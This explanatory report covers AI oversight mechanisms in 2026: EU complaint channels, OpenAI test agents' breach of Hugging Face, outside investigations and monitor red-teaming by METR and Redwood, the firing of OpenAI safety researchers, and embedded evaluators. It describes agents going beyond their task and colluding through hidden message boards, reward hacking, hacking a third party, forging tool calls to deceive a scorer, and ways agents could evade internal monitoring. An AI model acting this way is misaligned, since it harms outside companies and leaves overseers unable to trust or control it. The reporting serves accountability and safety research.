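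The Code is weaker on employees. It lists signs of a healthy risk culture, which include reminding staff each year of the whistleblower policy and not retaliating against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks. The sign about retaliation covers dangers as well as breaches, so it could help an employee whom the Directive does not protect. But these signs are indicators of good practice and do not give that employee a right to sue.

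In 2026, legislators further limited the Code's legal force through the Omnibus, which removed the Commission's power to make the Code generally valid across the EU. The grounds were that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a company is obeying the law. The AI Office can still monitor whether signatories keep their promises. An evaluator who loses access for publishing an awkward result can complain to the Office, but probably cannot enforce the Code in court.

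### One concern, three objectors

Suppose a developer releases an updated model in Europe without testing whether it will break into other companies' systems. An employee in its Paris office has records showing that managers cancelled the tests. She sends the records anonymously to the AI Office, which must tell her what it is doing in response, normally within three months. If the company identifies and dismisses her, it will have to prove that it did so for other reasons.

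A Lisbon firm that built accounting software on the same model has logged the model probing a bank's servers. The firm can file a complaint under Article 89(2), but it has to give its name and may wait indefinitely for a decision. It also doesn't know about the cancelled tests, so it may struggle to explain which rule the developer broke.

A campaign group in Berlin hears about the probing and wants the model withdrawn. It cannot use the customer's channel, and the AI Office will reject an Article 85 complaint about missing model tests. The group can send what it knows to the scientific panel, but 31 members would have to agree.

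The employee's records and the firm's logs would be much more persuasive together, but only the AI Office is likely to see both. The Office could then evaluate the model and ask the developer to withdraw it, but the update would stay on sale in the meantime.

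## Outside reviews of OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. That summer, OpenAI voluntarily let outsiders investigate what the agents had done and, in a separate project, test whether agents could evade the system that monitors them inside the company. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research supplied the reviewers for both projects. The reviewers saw transcripts, code and internal documents that the public has never seen, but they had no vote on what OpenAI did next.

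### How the agents reached Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proves the break-in. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into this way. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

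OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they shared an internal store of software packages. On 8 July one agent discovered that it could leave messages there in folder names. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, but they assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had got by cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have got full marks by submitting the flag.

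The agents instead set out to fool the scorer they had imagined. They hoped Hugging Face held records of other test runs that would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and by the following afternoon another was running its own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. They reached private database records and code, which they shared on the board, before Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. The attack was already fading by then because many of the agents had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators never found.

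An earlier incident had given OpenAI a warning. In late June, agents had gained administrator access to the same package store and were leaving each other messages there. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI paused some evaluations, replaced the store with a fresh copy and approved a restart on 7 July. Agents were messaging each other again the next day, three weeks before the outside investigators arrived.

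### Six days with the records

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was on contract to METR. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, mainly about which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. OpenAI added the question of whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was worth asking, and the impossible tasks did matter, though the answer also shifts some of the blame away from the models.

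The team planned to spend two days at OpenAI. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted gaps in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back and eventually gave them a broader set. In total, they received about 1,300 transcripts and spent six days on site. The transcripts included the agents' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The team also had a copy of the main message board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

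A company that chooses the records can influence the conclusions, so the team checked whether the set was complete. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They estimated from this that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Agents had also communicated in other places, but scans of the transcripts suggested that this was a small share of the total.

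The reviewers could not run the model behind about 95% of the attackers, an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. They therefore could not rerun the events with one detail changed to see what had caused the behaviour. They also had to request data and could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data.

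### AI analysts and their mistakes

The three reviewers would have had less than seven minutes for each transcript if they had all read for eight hours a day, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). They therefore had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and these agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model.

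The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacker had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked another AI analyst to review the episode, it said the first may have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues caught no analyst lying but were not confident they would have noticed.

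Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, called the investigation "not exactly a complete study". It quoted Greenblatt's own complaint that the AI analysts' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. The reviewers defend their use of AI by saying they could not have done the work in the time available without it. That is clearly true, but it is also a reason to give them more time.

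A plain text search for agents that had used the main board returned 1,196 transcripts, so the figure of about 1,200 participants doesn't depend on an AI's judgement. The reviewers' account of the agents' motives is less certain because it relies much more on that judgement.

### What the investigators added

OpenAI had already disclosed at Black Hat, a security conference, that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The investigators covered neither, but gave a detailed account of how and why the agents cooperated. OpenAI's later report drew partly on their work, so it is hard to say how much of this the company would have published without them.

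They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, even though agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. To get results that would help the others, some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing.

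The investigators also found that agents had tampered with the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contained faked tool calls, in which the agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the examples were small and obvious tests, and the agents that explained themselves said they were trying to trick the automated scorer, not human readers. The finding is still uncomfortable because people investigating an agent usually start with its transcript.

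The reviewers had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, or the quality of its own investigation and planned fixes. They also left out how the behaviour had developed in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Readers of their report can therefore learn a lot about why the attack happened, but not whether OpenAI has done enough to prevent another one.

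### Editing by the company under investigation

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the scope and terms of the engagement. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and the reviewers paraphrased others. It also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. The reviewers kept the right to say whether a redaction mattered, and they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

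Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged worrying that their work might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They said this affected judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. The admission makes them more believable, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher. Money was probably a smaller problem. METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it accepted free use of the company's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

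Cotra was less restrained when she wrote for herself on the blog Planned Obsolescence, where she called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one. OpenAI's control over the report evidently did not stop a reviewer from publishing her opinion of what the incident meant.

### The pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring

The other review began on 21 July, before the incident investigators arrived, and ended on 11 August. Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe it in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* as a pilot of high-access testing. METR and Redwood each sent one employee to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents for misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the company wants. The two reviewers tried to estimate how much of the agents' activity the system covered and to find out whether an agent could disable or subvert it.

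The two researchers could read OpenAI's internal code and documentation, along with the monitor's instructions and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building. These restrictions seem a sensible response to the fear that outsiders will take secrets to a rival, but they also meant that OpenAI staff watched the reviewers while they tested the company's defences.

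The researchers found several new vulnerabilities that could have let agents hide some of their actions from the monitor or escape restrictions on what they were allowed to do. The tests showed what was possible in principle, not that agents had done it. But *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) quotes METR as saying that such a system must "withstand deliberate, strategic, and sustained attacks" from the company's own agents, which no longer sounded far-fetched after July.

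The reviewers also estimated that only 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. That leaves 6% to 25% outside the system, and the monitor could still have missed bad behaviour in the eligible traffic.

OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every vulnerability they identified that affected its production safeguards. The company has an obvious interest in fixing these vulnerabilities and may well have done so, but the reviewers have not verified this, and outsiders have only its word. Its statement also does not cover any vulnerabilities that did not affect production safeguards.

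### Sixty-one pages and a summary

OpenAI's researchers and security staff received a 61-page report. The public got a much shorter summary on 22 October, more than ten weeks after the review ended. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that the reviewers said they had never intended the pilot to provide full public transparency.

OpenAI could also redact sensitive information from the summary, but on stricter terms than in the incident investigation. CNA reports that the reviewers could not independently disclose the redactions, although they had been able to in some earlier evaluations. METR had more freedom in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. There, it could tell readers whether redactions affected its conclusions. The reviewers said they expected more transparency in future.

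Publishing the details of a vulnerability could help an attacker, so there is a strong case for keeping them secret. There is a much weaker case for hiding whether a redaction matters, because a reviewer can say that the company removed something important without revealing what it was. Readers would then know to be careful with the rest.

An earlier exercise at Anthropic gave the public slightly more information. In March 2026 METR (2026) reported that it had found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring and that the company had since patched some of them. The full 26-page report was also private. But Anthropic had already published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, so METR could tell the public, without revealing the vulnerabilities, that none of them severely undermined that report's major claims.

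### What OpenAI did with the findings

OpenAI said the pilot's findings "helped strengthen safeguards as we expanded the system" and would shape its work with other evaluators. According to ITPro, it also presented the Hugging Face investigation as part of a longer record of outside testing that it now plans to deepen. The pilot probably improved OpenAI's security, since engineers can fix a vulnerability fairly quickly once someone shows it to them.

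The public evidence does not connect either review to a decision to pause, resume or release a model. OpenAI halted some training that summer, but the incident investigators could only explain what had gone wrong. They had agreed not to judge the company's safeguards or planned fixes, so they could not have told it whether it was safe to resume training.

The pilot reviewers studied the safeguards themselves, which would have been more useful for that decision. However, they assessed the system in use on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) quotes METR's warning that the exercise did not establish "the expanded system's current coverage". A week after the summary appeared, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a newer system with several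 automated layers and a human response. The pilot's results cannot show how well that version works.

To help decide whether training could safely resume, outsiders would have needed to test the expanded system before the restart and report to the people deciding. In November OpenAI agreed to let METR assess monitoring on its largest reinforcement learning run, which at least brings the reviewers closer to the decision.

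## Staff warnings and the dismissal of three safety researchers at OpenAI

Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times reported this on 29 September 2026. Two days later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had pushed for more cooperation with outside safety groups. OpenAI says the researchers mishandled sensitive information, which they call a pretext.

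### The emails before the breach

Times reporters Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman had seen messages in which the two employees raised their concerns. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. The Times article is also available as DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

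The emails are the best-documented part of this story, although the reporters did not publish them or specify which tests they concerned. The claim that nothing changed comes only from the employees, who spoke anonymously. Later accounts don't add independent confirmation. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relied on the Times, as did the members of Congress who took up the matter in October. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. In the comments the Times published, he did not dispute the exchange. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

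The reporters wrote that executives ignored the employees, but also reported that the executives answered them and gave a reason. The employees could raise objections with the people in charge but had no power to delay the tests.

They seem to have identified a real weakness. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late October OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face episode through its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. OpenAI ran the replay itself, knowing what had happened, and may not have been able to build such good monitors in the spring. Still, better monitoring might have given staff time to intervene. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also missed technical warning signs in the weeks before the breach.

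OpenAI did later listen to some of its staff. On 28 September it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its researchers had raised. By then the breach had made such concerns much harder to dismiss.

### From a proposal to a leak inquiry

Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper, co-authored by Wang and others, that urged companies to preserve their ability to read models' chains of thought. The Wall Street Journal investigated what followed in an article that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in a company Slack channel whose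 members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it with him.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He says he complained internally that METR would not get enough access. According to OpenAI, Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to make sure outside groups could not see the company's intellectual property.

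Greenblatt worked on that investigation as a contractor for METR, so he was both an investigator OpenAI had let in and an outside critic of designs that AI companies were considering. Some of Korbak's messages to him would have been part of Korbak's job, while others might not have been, and outsiders cannot tell which kind OpenAI objected to.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he too worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Eight days later US Senator Blumenthal asked OpenAI, among other questions, what it had done to find out whether the technique, "opaque recurrence", would affect its oversight of agents (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026).

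Within weeks of the article, OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Its security team called in several employees and asked Balesni, Korbak and Wang to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Security officers found that some of the researchers had set these messages to disappear. About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

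Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October. Le Goff's *OpenAI : nouvelle enquête sur trois licenciements contestés* spreads them over late September and early October, but this is hard to reconcile with simultaneous meetings. The news was public by the evening of 1 October, when Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quoted a campaigner complaining that Altman was firing "the very people hired to keep us safe".

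### What the researchers say they were told

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher reports | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mikita Balesni | Investigating the breach; seeking an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable | Spoke too much to outside safety groups; used disappearing messages | OpenAI authorised the contact, and he shared no secrets |
| Tomek Korbak | Main technical contact for METR | Dealt with an outside party through unapproved channels; used disappearing messages | Talking to METR was his job |
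| Jasmine Wang | Safety research | Repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

The three say OpenAI never explained in writing what information they had mishandled. They deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

In a public statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said the investigation had found a serious breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. They wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns and forgives mistakes made in good faith. The company told NPR that the three had broken its rules more than once and that the mishandling extended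 beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI alleged a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no details.

Those details matter most in Wang's case. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with her access to the executive's inbox, so its complaint must concern what she did with that access or something else it hasn't disclosed.

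OpenAI says it had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. His view gets some support from an incident in July, when researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems that could have let them read its staff's Slack messages. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, first called it "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, then apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. But disappearing messages also destroy a record that an employer investigating a leak has good reason to want, and that the dismissed researchers could have used to clear themselves.

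The two sides may also be judging the same conduct by different standards. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes the researchers as writing that they had followed "the working norms of the time". OpenAI, by contrast, refers to clear policies. In a fast-moving company, everyday practice may differ from the written rules. If that happened here, both accounts could be true, because the researchers could have broken the rules by doing things nobody had objected to before.

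OpenAI's best argument about motive is that its chief scientist, Pachocki, publicly shared the researchers' worry about models that humans cannot monitor, which makes that worry an unlikely reason to dismiss them. But the researchers were also arguing about how much outsiders should see, and OpenAI's leaders were more cautious about that.

In an earlier case, in April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety of future AI systems, said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The firings may show that OpenAI enforces its secrecy rules consistently, or that it is quick to use them against safety staff.

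### Would the law protect them?

Whether whistleblower law would protect the three depends on facts that OpenAI and the researchers have not made public. It is unclear whether any of them has sued or complained to an agency.

SB 53 protects only staff in safety-related roles when they warn about dangers that break no law. Korbak and Balesni probably qualify if their duties matched the public accounts, since both helped investigate a serious incident. Wang also worked on safety, but a court would need to know more about her responsibilities. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, covers all three, and the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would too if Congress passed it.

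None of these measures protects disclosures to an outside safety group. METR and Redwood are not public authorities and have no authority over OpenAI's staff. Korbak could argue that METR was investigating at OpenAI's invitation, so he was in effect talking to a colleague with the power to investigate. That argument would be difficult to make under SB 53, because the colleague must be another covered employee and METR's reviewers did not work for OpenAI.

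So these laws would probably not help Korbak if OpenAI dismissed him solely because of how he communicated with METR, even if he revealed no secrets. He might have a claim under his contract or some other law, but proving that talking to METR was his job would not be enough to win a whistleblower case.

Korbak would do better to rely on what he said inside the company. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and that he believed it fired him for this. Balesni says he took his proposal to a board member and a senior executive. Reports to superiors can be protected, but only if what they report also qualifies.

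To be protected under SB 53, the researchers would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger was catastrophic. A general worry about future designs would probably not be enough, but a warning that a particular model could escape control, supported by records from the Hugging Face breach, would be more likely to qualify.

Section 1102.5 has no such threshold, but it requires the employee to have reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the law. The researchers have publicly described dangers rather than illegal conduct. If one of them told a superior that OpenAI was violating its published safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow, that report could qualify for protection.

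If Korbak can show that he made a protected report, he must then show that it contributed to his dismissal. The timing and the lack of written reasons would help him. OpenAI would then have to prove, to the higher standard, that it would have fired him anyway. It wouldn't need to prove that he was The Information's source. It could point out that the inquiry followed a news article, not one of his complaints, and produce the rules he broke and records of earlier violations.

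Evidence about the other employees whom security staff questioned could be very important in judging OpenAI's explanation. That explanation would look weak if some of them had never criticised the company's plans and kept their jobs after similar chats with outsiders. It would look much stronger if OpenAI had dismissed people for the same conduct whatever their views on safety.

Wang would have to identify a protected report of her own. In July she signed an open letter calling for slower AI development, but neither SB 53 nor the federal bill explicitly protects public statements. Telling an executive that she had opened the wrong email was not a safety warning. If she took her concerns about new designs to a superior, she would face the same tests as Korbak. OpenAI would then have to show that it would have dismissed her over the email incident anyway. That could be hard if, as she says,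 the company left her access in place for nearly a year after she asked for it to be removed.

The federal bill has no casualty threshold, which would make one part of these cases easier. But the researchers would still have to meet its requirement that the company failed to respond appropriately to the danger. OpenAI could cite its published research on monitoring models and its support for an industry-wide commitment. The bill is also still pending, and new employment laws do not normally apply to earlier dismissals.

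The case of the two employees who sent the emails is simpler, because there is no report that OpenAI punished them. If they were covered employees warning of a catastrophic danger, SB 53 would forbid retaliation for an email to a superior, but it would not oblige the executive to act or reply. OpenAI would have owed them regular updates if they had used the anonymous channel that the law requires it to provide, so an employee who writes directly to an executive can have less right to an answer than one who reports anonymously.

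### The letter from Congress

On 29 October, a group of 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They sent 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. Constantin reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

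The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", which may be fair in ordinary speech but is uncertain in law. They asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. If that promise covered sharing with groups like METR, it would go further than SB 53 or the federal bill. The lawmakers also wanted OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

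OpenAI can decline to answer the letter, which came from individual members of Congress and is not a subpoena. News reports do not mention a reply, though OpenAI may have sent one privately. Its earlier reply to Casar gives little reason to expect a full answer. Casar wrote in August about the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI replied on 31 August without mentioning the two employees' warnings. Casar's office called that reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released the agents' logs, and Casar then demanded full answers by 15 September. He was still asking questions in the October letter, six weeks after that deadline.

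The researchers had also written to OpenAI's board and safety committees, in a letter they published on 8 October. They asked the company to bring in outside evaluators as it had promised, to ensure its models could still be monitored, and to protect open discussion between its researchers and outside experts. OpenAI's leaders promptly said they agreed with these recommendations, but the company gave no specific public explanation for the dismissals.

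### Secrecy and the fear of speaking

The evidence that the dismissals frightened other employees comes mainly from the dismissed researchers themselves. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. Wang feared that employees would not tell auditors what was really going on. All three want to show that OpenAI treated them badly, and nobody has published a survey of staff before and after the dismissals. Reports in November that OpenAI employees were still arguing over releases and training suggest the company had not silenced all dissent.

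The dismissals could plausibly discourage other employees from dealing with outsiders, even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for all three. If employees know that three safety researchers lost their jobs after dealing with outsiders, but not exactly which rule any of them broke, their safest course is to avoid outsiders, including those the company has invited in.

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two colleagues (2026) point out that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Companies that signed this voluntary agreement promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Koch and his colleagues accuse OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly firing people for doing so. They help whistleblowers professionally, and their accusation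 assumes that the researchers shared only what OpenAI had promised to share, which is disputed. Even so, employees had good reason to notice the timing.

OpenAI also has good reasons to guard its model designs. Anthropic likewise tells its staff not to discuss model architectures with METR. Insiders also pose a real threat. On 13 October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI company.

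According to people familiar with OpenAI's practices, anyone with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects. Staff had complained about this to leaders and the board for years. Such broad access strengthens the case for tighter rules, but it also means that many employees might have been able to give The Information details about Astra. Contact with Greenblatt is weak evidence that any of the three researchers did so.

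OpenAI could make its account more credible without publishing secrets such as a model's design. It could give the researchers written reasons, or let someone independent examine the evidence and say whether it supports the dismissals. OpenAI may worry about a lawsuit, and it says it wants to keep employment matters private, but the three people whose privacy is at stake have asked for the details.

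The researchers had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR, but on 16 November the company signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. Zvi quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors will have discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work. Those discussions will be much less useful if staff are afraid to be frank. Korbak wants AI companies to set clear rules for how employees may deal with auditors. OpenAI could easily tell staff which channels they may use and which subjects are off limits, and this would protect the company's secrets better than leaving employees to guess.

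## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups assess its models from inside the company, two months after Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic had made a similar promise, and on 15 October it announced that six METR staff were working in its offices on company laptops. Under the known terms, METR can see and publish more at Anthropic than any of the four groups can at OpenAI. Neither company has said that an evaluator may delay a training run or a release.

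### The September pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September urging AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). He proposed bringing outside evaluators into the companies, and Reuters reports that he wanted them to have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic said the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

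Altman matched the promise the same day, saying that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Days later OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence" and control their findings, though companies could protect sensitive information. It also wanted companies and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing and to disclose methods and conflicts of interest.

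The two men promised access like an employee's, and promised the evaluators control over what they publish. The promise of access is vague because employees have different levels of access, from a payroll clerk to the chief scientist. The promise about publishing depends on what counts as sensitive, and a company has an interest in defining that broadly.

The negotiations were harder than the pledges suggested. According to two people who spoke to Reuters, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, though by 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators. The companies had also discussed having their own employees watch the embedded teams. Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew would control their methods and conclusions, but that it kept the right to approve reports by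 new ones.

OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* confirms that this was not true of the summer pilot.

### What METR and Apollo asked for

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early statement in which METR called its work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others informal. METR had wanted formal arrangements for years, along with commitments to provide access before developers scaled up or deployed new models, but it did not yet have them.

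On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published a detailed proposal. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes three assessments of a developer's internal work:

- Alignment: what the developer's internal incidents reveal, and whether its training may suppress evidence of worse misbehaviour.
- Control: whether its internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
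- Acceleration: how much AI is speeding up the growth of the company's own capabilities.

To do this work, an evaluator has to examine how a model was trained, because a model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor instead of behaving better. Chatting with the finished model isn't enough to find this out. METR therefore wants access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have" (quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). That standard is better than "employee-like" because it specifies which employee. METR also asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

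Apollo likewise says that a truly independent assessment requires an employee's level of access. That access would include all relevant data, logs and documentation, even if the developer was trying to hide something unfavourable, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. John Steidley, chief of staff at Palisade Research, another safety group, gives the example of a model that does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. Only the training records can show whether the developer trained it to do well on that test.

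### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic divides its outside evaluators into three tiers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
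2. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public.
3. The third tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights. METR is the only member.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic also listed four conditions that evaluators of frontier models should meet. They need the expertise to notice when a test is failing, for example because the model is only pretending to be well behaved. They also need financial and operational independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions.

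First-tier evaluators don't meet the last condition. Anthropic says new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to build a working relationship. That would justify letting the company correct a draft, but Anthropic doesn't need the right to approve the whole report to do that. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review.

Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, meets the condition on independence less easily. In September Anthropic named Faculty its first embedded evaluator, to test models and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic will pay for the work, and it already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty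 may do excellent work, but a harsh report could lose Accenture other business with Anthropic as well as the evaluation contract.

METR does not accept payment. Its six staff have tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that the company encourages this.

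There are three exceptions: customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Reuters calls these off limits, while CNA's shorter report, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, treats them as grounds for redaction. Both descriptions may well be correct.

The exception for architecture could matter a good deal because it covers designs that let a model reason without writing its thoughts down, which researchers at OpenAI had been arguing about. If METR cannot discuss architecture, it may struggle to learn whether Anthropic is planning a model that is harder to monitor, though it could still notice the effects in the model's behaviour.

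METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI gives its assessors access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to the announcement that Zvi quotes. The assessors will focus on models during training and internal use. OpenAI wants their work to complement its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

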